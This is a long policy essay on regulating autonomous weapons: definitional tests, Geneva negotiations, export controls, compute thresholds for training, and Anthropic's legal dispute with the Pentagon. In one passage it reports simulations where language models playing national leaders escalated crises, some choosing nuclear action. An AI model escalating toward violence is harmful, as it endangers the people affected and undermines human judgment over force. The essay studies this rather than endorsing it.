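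Proponents of narrow agreements reply that adopting them does not rule out arms control. Cold War history supports this. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow one day after the Incidents at Sea agreement. The smaller agreement evidently did not prevent the treaty, though it did not produce it either, since the treaty had taken years to negotiate.

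How much a rule legitimises autonomous weapons depends on its terms. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch does not legitimise a drone that hunts infantry. Scharre's general principle does legitimise some autonomous weapons, but so would the regulated tier of the treaty that most campaigners want, so they can hardly object to his proposal on that ground. They have a stronger objection to agreeing such rules first, because governments that have already secured rules for the weapons they want may see little reason to negotiate a ban on the others.

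## Can autonomous weapons be told apart from ordinary automation?

A treaty on autonomous weapons, a national directive and a ban on anti-personnel swarms all need a rule for which machines they cover, and it is not obvious that a good one exists. People usually classify weapons by munition, delivery system or purpose. Conn (2025) points out that autonomy is instead a capability that engineers can design into weapons of every class. Parts of it, such as navigation and obstacle avoidance, are already widespread in modern arsenals, as well as in farm drones, warehouse robots and cars.

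Governments have to distinguish autonomous weapons from weapons that people control, and also from civil machines that move and recognise objects by themselves. A definition that distinguishes an autonomous drone from a piloted one may still not distinguish a weapon from an autonomous crop sprayer.

### Three tests and three machines

Under a capability test, a system counts as an autonomous weapon if it can find and attack targets by itself. Under a purpose test, it counts if its makers designed it to do so. Under a use test, it counts only when somebody uses it that way.

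The Geneva elements of September 2026 rely on capability, while American rules mix tests of capability and intent. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to guided munitions "capable of automated target selection". The Senate bill, in the version on GovInfo, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage" targets that a human operator has already selected. A weapon that could do more than its makers intended might pass as semi-autonomous under that wording.

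| Machine | Capability test | Purpose test | Use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone with its autonomous mode switched off | Counts | Depends on what the maker says the mode is for | Does not count until somebody switches the mode on |
| Civil inspection drone | Does not count, because it has no weapon | Does not count | Does not count unless somebody arms it and lets it choose targets |
| Air-defence gun with an automatic mode | Counts | Counts if the purpose is automatic fire, but not if the purpose must be killing people | Counts only in automatic mode |

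Suppose an army owns 500 strike drones whose software can find and attack vehicles, but its pilots fly every mission by hand. All 500 count under the capability test, although none has ever chosen a target. Whether that is a mistake depends on the rule. If the rule only requires human control during an attack, the army already complies and can keep the drones. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that several delegations made this point in 2025, saying that a weapon can fall under the characterisation without being illegal. But a ban on possession would force the army to scrap the drones even though its pilots control them.

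The use test has the opposite defect, because it would count none of the army's 500 drones as autonomous weapons until their autonomous mode was switched on. The army could keep them all, train with them and switch on that mode on the first night of a war.

It is also unclear whether a drone is still "capable of" autonomous attack if the manufacturer removes the targeting software but can send it back as an update within minutes. If it is, a great many modern armed drones count as capable. If it isn't, an army can avoid the rule by keeping the software on a server. The understanding that the chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded on 4 September does not address this problem, which seems to be the hardest one for the capability test.

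A power company's drone follows a transmission line, recognises a cracked insulator among sound ones and flies closer to photograph it. It identifies and selects objects much as an autonomous weapon would. The drone falls outside the capability test only because the GGE on LAWS's characterisation, in its December 2025 wording, requires a combination that includes "one or more weapons". That is the right result for the power company, but the test also excludes any civil fleet that an army could arm later.

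A purpose test would be worse, because the drone might still officially be a civil product after soldiers had armed it. In den Bosch made a similar objection when China asked for wording about design. According to the United Nations transcript, he cited the 88-millimetre gun, which was designed to shoot at aircraft but turned out to be highly effective against tanks.

The Phalanx air-defence gun counts as an autonomous weapon under the capability test, which worried some delegations. Czechia warned against automatically covering air and missile defences, or the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle. It wanted to consider both the technical design and what people and software each do in a particular operation.

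China proposed to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It argued that a device meant to mark or light up targets could kill somebody in extreme circumstances but should not count. The wording would exclude the Phalanx, but also a drone designed to destroy tanks, even though the tank crews would die. Other proposals dealt with China's example while excluding fewer weapons. Brazil suggested "physical force" and Switzerland "force", either of which might leave out a device that only marks targets.

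The capability test is probably the best way to decide which weapons an agreement covers. It includes too many weapons, but negotiators can correct that with exemptions or with lighter rules for guns like the Phalanx. The errors of a purpose test are harder to correct, because the government that wants the weapon also controls the documents that describe its purpose. A use test is still suitable for deciding whether a particular attack was lawful.

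### Who chose the target?

Many ordinary guided missiles can steer themselves to a target after launch, so a definition based only on capability would cover a large part of every modern arsenal. The Geneva text deals with this by exempting a system when people have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets".

Delegations argued at length over where to put the word "specific". Bangladesh and others wanted "group of specific targets", so that people would have to determine each target in the group. In den Bosch refused because the word "group" would then add nothing.

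CNAS (2021) describes how the US Army Tactical Missile System was designed to release several small guided munitions over a group of armoured vehicles that operators had selected. Each munition would then search for a vehicle and attack it without further human involvement. The chair's wording would exempt the missile if the operators picked out that particular formation, but Bangladesh's wording would not, because nobody chose the individual vehicles.

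The exemption is less convincing when more time passes between the human decision and the attack. Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer the weapon operates, and Pakistan was concerned about weapons released against a set of targets over an extended period. The chair therefore proposed that people must also determine "the moment of engagement". Singapore objected that nobody can do this even for a torpedo, since the target moves. Britain preferred "circumstances of engagement", while the United States suggested "timing of the attack". Türkiye opposed any such condition because it would classify a drone as autonomous if a human chose the target but the drone picked the moment to strike.

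No natural boundary separates autonomous weapons from ordinary automation. A missile that reaches a column of tanks in twenty seconds and a drone that circles for six hours before attacking the same column differ mainly in how much can change between launch and strike. Negotiators could set a maximum number of minutes for that interval, but the number would be somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit.

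### The dispute over "identify"

The draft that delegations discussed in September 2025 required only that a weapon "select and engage" a target. A few delegations wanted to restore "identify", which had appeared in earlier drafts. Varella reports that researchers from the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security and the University of Utrecht noticed delegations using the word in two senses.

"Identify" can mean recognising that something on the battlefield matches a stored description of a target, or it can mean creating that description. If a weapon had to create the description, nearly every existing autonomous weapon would fall outside the text. The Harpy would be excluded because people gave it its list of radar signals. A drone that hunted infantry by itself would also be excluded if an engineer had programmed it with a description of infantry. The ICRC raised the same concern.

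The chair put "identify" back and added a sentence under which a system still counts as an autonomous weapon if a human sets the target parameters. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that a few observers found this sentence inadequate in January. The version discussed in September was more explicit. It applied even if a human being "designs, programs, or otherwise determines a set of potential targets" or their characteristics, which would exclude the narrow reading fairly well.

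Sari proposes putting less weight on the words that connect these verbs, such as "and". People narrow down the possible targets at many stages before a weapon is launched, so he argues that neither identification nor selection is ever fully automated. He would define the weapons by the division of labour between operator and system. This fits the cases above better, since the exemption for specific groups of targets already depends on what the operator decided. But outsiders would need to know how an army conducts its attacks, which is much harder to find out than what its weapons can do.

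### China's five traits, and a definition based on machine learning

In a working paper of 2018, China told the expert group that lethal autonomous weapons should have at least five characteristics:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control during the entire task.
- **No possibility of termination:** nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
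- **Indiscriminate effect:** the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

Few weapons, if any, meet this definition. The crew of a Phalanx can switch it off. The Harpy attacks only radars and does not learn. A drone that hunted infantry without supervision would still distinguish soldiers from their surroundings, and its maker would have little reason to let it retrain itself in flight. No sensible general would order a weapon with all five traits, because it would be as dangerous to her own troops as to the enemy.

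China later used the same traits to describe the "unacceptable" weapons that states should prohibit, as opposed to the acceptable ones they should regulate. This is more reasonable than using the traits to define the whole subject, but it would prohibit almost no weapons. China accepted a much wider characterisation when it joined the consensus of September 2026.

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues criticise a definition with a requirement like China's last trait because it leaves out most weapons now in use or close to use. They propose two criteria instead. First, the system must need machine learning to function, in a way that creates particular risks, such as failing in unfamiliar terrain. Second, the machine learning must contribute to decisions about lethal force, or to advice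 on those decisions, whether or not a human oversees the system.

This definition excludes the Phalanx and the Harpy but includes decision-support software and drones with learned terminal guidance. It helps identify weapons that may fail in strange ways, but it is less useful for a treaty about weapons that attack without human involvement, because it groups them with software that only gives advice.

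### Going through the parts

None of these definitions would help a customs officer opening a crate of drone parts. About forty states coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps separate lists of munitions and dual-use goods. The lists are not binding in themselves, and each government issues its own licences. The table shows how such controls generally apply to the parts of a small armed drone.

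| Part | Civil use | Export control | What a stricter rule would affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Filming, farming, surveying | Licences for many drones with longer endurance, and for military designs | All drones, piloted or not |
| Flight controller | Stabilises hobby and commercial drones | Mostly free, unless made for missiles or long-range drones | Hobbyists and industry |
| Camera | Phones, cars, security | Ordinary cameras free, many faster thermal cameras licensed | Night operations, including rescue |
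| Processor | Phones, robots, cars | Strictest for data-centre AI chips, with broader bans for Russia | Most modern electronics |
| Recognition model | Driver assistance, inspection, rescue | Published software generally free, software made for weapons listed as munitions | Research and open-source software |
| Radio link | Remote control and video | Ordinary radios free, some jam-resistant ones licensed | Mainly piloted drones |
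| Warhead | None, although explosives have civil uses | Munitions list and domestic explosives law | All armed drones |

The warhead is the easiest part to restrict, since few civilians need one, but it does not show whether a pilot or software chooses the target. The recognition model is much better evidence of that, but it is among the hardest parts to restrict because anyone can copy it. Rules on radio links might backfire, because armies that could not get good links for piloted drones would have another reason to want drones that work without them.

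The ICRC most wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but these may be the hardest to distinguish from civilian technology by their software alone. A model that recognises one army's air-defence vehicles has an obvious military purpose, while models that recognise people have many civil uses, such as helping cars avoid pedestrians and rescue teams find lost hikers.

The parts of an autonomous weapon don't have to be in one machine. In September the chair replaced "functionally integrated" in the characterisation with "operate together", and Pakistan accepted this on the understanding that it covers components in separate units. An autonomous weapon could then consist of a camera drone, a computer in a van and a launcher several kilometres away. If a person in the van approves each target, the computer is only a decision-support system, but the same hardware could fire without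 anyone's approval.

A rule could have more effect where manufacturers combine the parts. A government could refuse to buy or license an armed system whose software can go from recognizing a target to attacking it without a person's approval. It could also control target data made specifically for weapons, and weapons testing contracts. These steps would affect arms companies, which governments already license, and spare most civil firms. But they would miss a workshop near the front that arms civil drones. Outsiders would also have to inspect software to check whether a state was complying.

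### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

Dual-use technologies, as CNAS (2023) observes, are harder to regulate than purely military ones.

 

However, almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, and states have still limited warships, missiles and nuclear programmes. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed an explanation for why dual use prevents some agreements and not others.

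They describe each technology by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from civilian to military use. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology.

If military and civil activity look alike, the parties to an agreement need closer monitoring to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, closer monitoring exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for banned weapons may learn how the country makes its other drones. When both problems are severe, any inspection good enough to catch cheating reveals more than governments will accept, a situation Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

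Long-range rockets show how much it matters whether weapons can be told apart from other uses of the same technology, although they were never in the dead zone. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in silos, while larger space rockets flew from well-known sites. American intelligence could tell them apart, and Washington stopped demanding inspections in the talks that limited missiles. Rockets had few uses throughout this period, so the change came from being able to tell missiles and space rockets apart.

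Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies in 29 cases, counting some more than once because they changed over time. Five cases fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance.

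Small autonomous drones seem to belong there too. They can look like civilian drones and have similar supply chains and software, and both armies and companies use them widely. Vaynman and Volpe are just as pessimistic about military AI in general, because any sign of its purpose may be deep in the code.

The theory fits small drones well but is limited as a forecast for autonomous weapons as a whole, because it considers only whether observers can tell military technology from civil technology. A self-propelled howitzer is clearly military, but an observer may be unable to tell whether its crew or its software chooses the targets. An autonomous howitzer would therefore count as easy to distinguish under the theory but still be hard to regulate. The Harpy is also clearly a weapon, but its maker has openly advertised how it finds targets.

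The evidence for the dead zone is also thin, since it comes from only five cases. Armies tend to integrate the technologies they find most useful, so states may have failed to limit drones because they wanted them, regardless of what inspectors could have learned. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other factors matter and try to isolate the effect of technology, but integration is hard to separate from military value.

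The history of chemical weapons suggests that the prospects for banning a weapon depend more on how widely armies use it than on how widely the economy uses the underlying technology. Chemistry is used throughout civil industry, but chemical weapons had only a narrow military role, and in 1993 states agreed to ban them, with inspections. Small drones now have a very wide military role, which makes a ban on them look less likely.

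Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states facing a dead zone should try to manage behaviour instead of capabilities, even though they could then respond only after a violation. Limits on the area and duration of an attack would manage behaviour, as would Shugart's rules for encounters at sea, whereas a ban on owning autonomous drones would restrict a capability.

### Where regulators have drawn the line

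The EU's AI Act bases its military exclusion on what a system is used for, regardless of whether the user is an army or a company. If a firm sells the same recognition software to a power company and an army, the Act applies to the power company's copy but not to a copy the army uses only for defence. If the army later lends its copy to the police, the Act applies to that copy too.

This is workable because the Act only has to determine who must follow civil product rules. It does not prevent anyone from turning civil software into a weapon, and it stops applying once they do, so it does not need to define an autonomous weapon.

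Export controls combine technical limits with checks on the buyer. The Wassenaar list covers civil drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for an hour or more, and some with shorter endurance if they can take off in strong gusts. Officials can verify these figures, but they have nothing to do with autonomy. A long-range mapping drone may therefore need a licence, while a short-range drone that could hunt people does not unless it was designed or modified for military use.

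China, which makes most of the world's small civil drones, introduced export controls in September 2023 on some drones and parts, including some engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment. A year later it dropped temporary restrictions on some consumer models but banned exporting any civil drone if the exporter knows the buyer will use it for military purposes. Rules about the buyer can cover goods that no technical list would, but they depend on what the seller knows, and mass-market goods pass through too many resellers for a manufacturer to track. DJI, the largest manufacturer, suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but soldiers on both sides kept flying its drones.

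Some robot makers have tried to make this distinction themselves. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to weaponise their mobile robots or the software that runs them, not to help others do so, and to review customers' plans when possible. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

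The promise was voluntary and applied only to those six companies. Ghost Robotics, an American competitor whose robot dog had appeared with a rifle at an army trade show in 2021, did not sign. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog firing a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia. Journalists noted that it resembled a Unitree model. Unitree denied selling to the Chinese military, though the military could have bought the robot through a dealer. Boston Dynamics supported a proposed Massachusetts law against arming robots, but the bill had exceptions for the military and its contractors.

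The pledge shows that companies can distinguish civil robots from weapons in what they do themselves, because a firm knows whether it is fitting a gun to its robot. The distinction usually fails after the sale, when the firm has much less control over what happens to the robot.

### What would settle the question

Much of this disagreement could be tested. Governments could give engineers from several countries a mix of civil drones, piloted armed drones and autonomous armed drones, and ask them to work out which is which. The engineers would first look at the outside of the machines, then watch them operate, and finally examine their software. If they identified most of the machines correctly before examining the software, a treaty on possession would look much more practical than Vaynman and Volpe's theory implies. If they needed the software, the treaty's practicality would depend on whether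 states would let inspectors see it.

The trial should count how often civil drones are wrongly marked as weapons, which would burden industry, and how often weapons are missed, which would let states cheat. It should also use machines whose owners have tried to disguise them, because a cheating state would disguise its weapons.

A second trial could measure how long a military unit needs to turn a civil fleet into autonomous weapons that work reliably in combat. The results could stay secret except for a rough range of times. If the conversion takes months, other states might notice the testing and training, but if it takes days, a ban on finished weapons would give them very little warning.

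The expert group can settle part of the question without any trial. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the review conference's president expects the group's work over the next two years to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate. Delegations could attach a list of worked examples to the instrument, including a drone with its autonomous mode switched off, a drone that lacks only a software update, and a missile that releases munitions over a chosen formation. If they cannot agree on how to classify those three, they disagree about which weapons their shared characterisation covers.

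## Would limits on advanced AI reach autonomous weapons?

Negotiators can set a compute threshold without defining an autonomous weapon, but the threshold restrains a weapon only if training its software takes more compute than the threshold allows. MIRI's draft requires approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibits new ones above 10^24, but training ordinary recognition software takes far less compute than either limit.

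### Training a recognition network

ResNet-50, which Microsoft researchers published in 2015, is a standard network for recognising objects in images. To process one image, a computer does about 4 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, which makes about 8 billion FLOP. During training it must also work out how to adjust the network after each image. That takes about twice as much again, so each image costs 24 billion FLOP. The usual recipe goes 90 times through ImageNet, a public collection with 1.28 million training photographs. The total is:

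8 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP

The approval threshold is about 3,600 times higher.

An H100 chip can do nearly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to sixteen of them at an undeclared site. Running at 40 percent of that speed, sixteen chips would train ResNet-50 in about seven minutes and reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. (The one-week limit that Scher and colleagues give for the same chips is consistent with about 50 percent use and 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast.) Image networks often use less than 40 percent of a chip's speed, but even at 10 percent, training ResNet-50 would take only half an hour.

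The inputs would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the result. An army would probably want to recognise several objects in each image and use larger images, which takes more compute, but the total could grow a lot and still stay below the threshold. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much either. A single H100 can train ResNet-50 in about two hours, so a limit low enough to cover that would apply to almost every university laboratory.

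A few recognition networks do come close. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation used to train AI models, lists one from 2018 at 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP and one from 2019 at 2.6 × 10^22. These were among the largest at the time, and a weapon that has to tell a tank from a lorry does not need their accuracy on a thousand kinds of everyday object.

The calculation does not show that a network trained with so little compute would work in battle. ImageNet consists of everyday photographs, while an army needs labelled pictures of enemy vehicles from above, in smoke and under camouflage nets. It also has to test the network in many places. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Data and testing may well be harder to get than chips, but a limit on FLOP would not restrict either of them.

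### Robot models

A recognition network only labels what appears in camera images, whereas a vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the plate on the stove", and produces a robot's movements. Developers usually start from an existing model trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots. Under the draft, if the existing model is older than the agreement, only the further training counts towards the limits.

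Few developers publish FLOP totals, but many publish how many chips they used and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by the time and the chips' speed, again assuming 40 percent utilization, gives a rough estimate of the total. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) reports using eight H100s for two days, which works out to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the approval threshold, and eight chips is half the number that anyone could keep without declaring them.

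*InstructVLA* (2025) used 64 older A100 chips for 39 hours over two stages. Its developers then repeated the first stage on eight similar chips in two and a half days, and this version, which used less compute, did slightly better in simulated tests. *LAP* (2026) took about 50 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips. Nvidia's model for humanoid robots used the most compute of these projects, roughly 50,000 H100-hours according to *GR00T N1* (2025). The totals in the third column below and the figure of 10^23 for GR00T N1.5 come from Epoch AI.

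| Model | Robot training alone (FLOP) | Including earlier training (FLOP) | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InstructVLA* | 1 × 10^21 | No estimate | No approval for the run, but the 64 chips belong at a declared site |
| *LAP* | 4 × 10^21 | No estimate | The same |
| π0.5, from Physical Intelligence | No estimate | 6 × 10^22 | Approval if the developer trains everything anew |
| *GR00T N1* | 7 × 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^23 | Approval |
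| GR00T N1.5, its successor | 1 × 10^23 | 5.8 × 10^23 | Approval, and at the limit for further training of an older model |

These numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI left out many robot models because it could not estimate their training compute to within a factor of about 30. But most robot-specific runs are below 10^22 FLOP, and adapting a finished model takes much less compute. In *RoboSeed* (2026), that adaptation took 174 to 288 hours on a single H200 chip, or at most 4 × 10^20 FLOP. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) mentions a model that trains in eight hours on one consumer graphics card.

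One exception is the training reported in *FineVLA* (2026), which adapted a model with 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 256 H200s for about 40 hours. That training used about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would need approval. The resulting model describes robots' actions in words but does not control a robot.

A threshold for single runs can also miss a large project. The LAP team's main model stayed below the approval threshold, but its runs, about 200 in all, used a total of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, thirty times that threshold.

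The largest robot models may not stay below the ban for long. The computation used to train leading AI models grows about fourfold a year, according to Epoch. If robot-specific training grew at that rate from 10^23 FLOP in mid-2025, it would reach 10^24 in early 2027. But Epoch thinks a shortage of data limits robotics more than a shortage of computation. The largest robot models typically use about 1 percent of the computation used for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, even though some of the same companies build both.

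These figures probably overstate what a drone needs, because most robot models learn to handle objects, which is harder than navigating. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found that autonomous robots already deliver food and inspect infrastructure commercially, while most grasping and assembly tasks remain in the laboratory. A drone that searches a road and flies into a vehicle has to navigate and recognise its target, but not pick anything up. The robot figures are a better guide to future ground robots that would open doors or clear buildings.

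### Could weapons come to need frontier models?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that robotics has depended only weakly on frontier models. It says robot makers use small vision-language models because these already recognise objects and understand commands well enough. A 3-billion-parameter model was enough for Physical Intelligence's π0, for example. Future frontier models could still make the slow collection of robot data unnecessary, perhaps by building far more realistic simulations.

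Some evidence from November 2026 suggests that model size is beginning to matter. *ScaleVLA* (2026) compares robot models built on vision-language models of 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. With ten demonstrations, the largest succeeded in 87.8 percent of attempts, slightly more than the smallest did with fifty. On a test of unfamiliar situations, it succeeded in 45.1 percent, against at most 31.3 percent for the others. It also plugged in a real charger nine times out of ten instead of four, but ten attempts are too few to be sure of the difference.

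Frontier models can also control robots through tools and programs that they write themselves. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in a simulated robotics competition that used an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks. The agent could solve some tasks that the entrants' own robot model could not. Anthropic found that a chat model with no robotics training could sometimes walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze. None of the models it tested could control a humanoid without a separate model trained for movement.

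Small weapons would have trouble using the largest models directly. Stored at one byte per parameter, a model of 552 billion parameters fills the memory of seven H100 chips, which a warship could carry but a small drone cannot. The drone would have to use a model in a data centre by radio, and armies want terminal guidance largely because enemies jam radio links.

Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. If recognition software in drones came to depend on distillation, a cap on training would prevent developers from using better large models for it, but they could still use the ones that exist today.

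### Where armies already use advanced models

General-purpose models are more useful to armies for decision support, where the input is mostly reports, messages and images from many sources. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American command strategy that relies on AI to organise and analyse information from all the services so that commanders can act faster. Older decision-support software did some of this without language models. Project Maven, for example, began in 2017 by marking objects in drone video.

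Language models may also escalate a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment in which five models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated early, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later study of twelve newer models had similar results, and better reasoning did not eliminate the problem. A cap on training would not remove models like these from command posts.

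Conventional programs can already do some of the work of coordinating many vehicles. They can divide a search area among drones or keep them from colliding, and light shows fly thousands of drones along planned routes. An advanced model might help more with turning a commander's order into tasks and revising the plan after heavy losses. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Hivemind, an American system already in use, as both a command tool and a coordinator of drone swarms, but that does not show that it needs a frontier model.

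Better models would probably help weapons makers most with writing and testing software, since an autonomous weapon is largely software. The maze test shows that a chat model can write working control tools. But ameliakmichael notes that coding agents have not yet dramatically sped up robotics, perhaps because real-world data is still missing.

The evidence on weapons design is even thinner. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC interview in which the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained that Anthropic's terms prohibit "weapons development". The Pentagon evidently wants such help, but his complaint doesn't show how good the help would be.

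### Gaza and Iran

In November 2023 the Israeli military confirmed on its website that it used a system called the Gospel to produce targets quickly. Most public information about a second system, Lavender, comes from the press. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on some targets, although a check had found that about 10 percent of the system's identifications were wrong. The military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

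If the magazine was right, Lavender rated people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. Ordinary machine learning can do that with far less than 10^22 FLOP. A cap on advanced AI would therefore not have covered the most notorious targeting system in Gaza. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered it either, because people approved the strikes.

General-purpose AI was also used in the war in Gaza. Microsoft confirmed in May 2025 that it had sold AI services, including translation, to Israel's defence ministry. It said it had found no evidence of their use to harm people, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

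Officials have confirmed much less than newspapers have reported about the use of AI in American operations against Iran in 2026. A Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*) that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", which confirms earlier use but not its purpose. CNBC, as relayed by Freedom Bunker, reported that Anthropic's models supported operations in the Iran war after contract talks had collapsed. The Washington Post's figure of 1,000 targets in the first day is also only a press claim, and neither report establishes how carefully people reviewed the targets.

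Even if every press claim is true, a halt to new training might only have kept the military from getting better models for the next war.

### Anthropic's attempt to set limits

Even without a treaty, a company that supplies an advanced model could try to limit autonomous weapons by forbidding customers to use its model in them. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon. It refused to allow its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or, according to MeriTalk, in mass surveillance. Claude was already running on classified American systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

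Anthropic and the Pentagon may not agree on what the restrictions were. Michael said Anthropic's terms also prohibited "battlefield management applications", which would rule out much decision support. If they did, it is hard to see how the military could have used Claude in the Iran war under those terms.

On 3 March, after the talks failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Each designation lets the Pentagon bar Anthropic's products from its contracts, including its contracts with other companies. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

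Anthropic won in California, where the court permanently blocked its designation as a supply chain risk. The judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The designation rested on a law about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

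Anthropic lost in Washington, where a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person". The majority held that the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent, but the dissenting judge disagreed.

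According to Steptoe's summary, the government showed that researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude and received refusals. It also showed that Anthropic had called a possible military operation a violation of its terms. The majority accepted that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later fixed the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

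On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

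Anthropic kept control of its own product in the sense that Claude is not steering American weapons, since the Pentagon says it no longer uses the model. But Anthropic did not change what the Pentagon may do with other companies' models, and OpenAI soon signed its own agreement. Similarly, Google let its Project Maven contract lapse in 2019 after staff protests, and the Pentagon carried on with other companies.

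Developers' published policies have mostly become more permissive. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024 but kept a rule against developing weapons. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Policies restrict use even less when anyone can download the model. Chinese researchers with military links built ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence, on a Llama model whose licence prohibited military use.

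Several large suppliers acting together could do more than Anthropic did alone, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes that riskier for them. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* points out that the government could now use the law against other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its military needs. A company can probably survive losing Pentagon business, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, though it claims the exclusion has cost it billions in sales.

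Supplier control also works only if militaries need the supplier's product. A company's chatbot policy does not affect an army that trains its own recognition network on a few chips.

### Untouched, slowed or stopped

The table applies MIRI's limits to each function, assuming that states obey them and that armies have no exemption.

| Function | Effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radar-homing weapons and rule-based air defence | Untouched | They work without machine learning |
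| Recognising vehicles or people | Untouched | Training takes thousands of times less than the approval threshold |
| Navigation and terminal guidance | Untouched | Small models and ordinary software are enough |
| Decision support with present models | Untouched | The limits apply to training, not use |
| Better decision support | Slowed | Armies can adapt old models but cannot get much larger new ones |
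| Coordinating many vehicles | Untouched for routine movement, perhaps slowed for planning | Only planning seems likely to benefit much from advanced models |
| Writing and testing weapons software, and designing weapons | Slowed | Present tools remain, but their successors do not arrive |
| Ground robots for varied tasks | Slowed | The largest training runs need approval and declared chips |
| Any function that needs a new model above 10^24 FLOP | Stopped | The draft prohibits the training |

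The cap would not affect a drone that hunts infantry, the weapon that the ICRC most wants to prohibit. It would stop only AI that armies do not have yet, and it isn't clear that any autonomous weapon needs such AI. Miotti's proposed ban on possessing large models would restrict decision-support systems more, because his limit is 10^24 FLOP and Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times that. Armies could still keep their drones under his ban.

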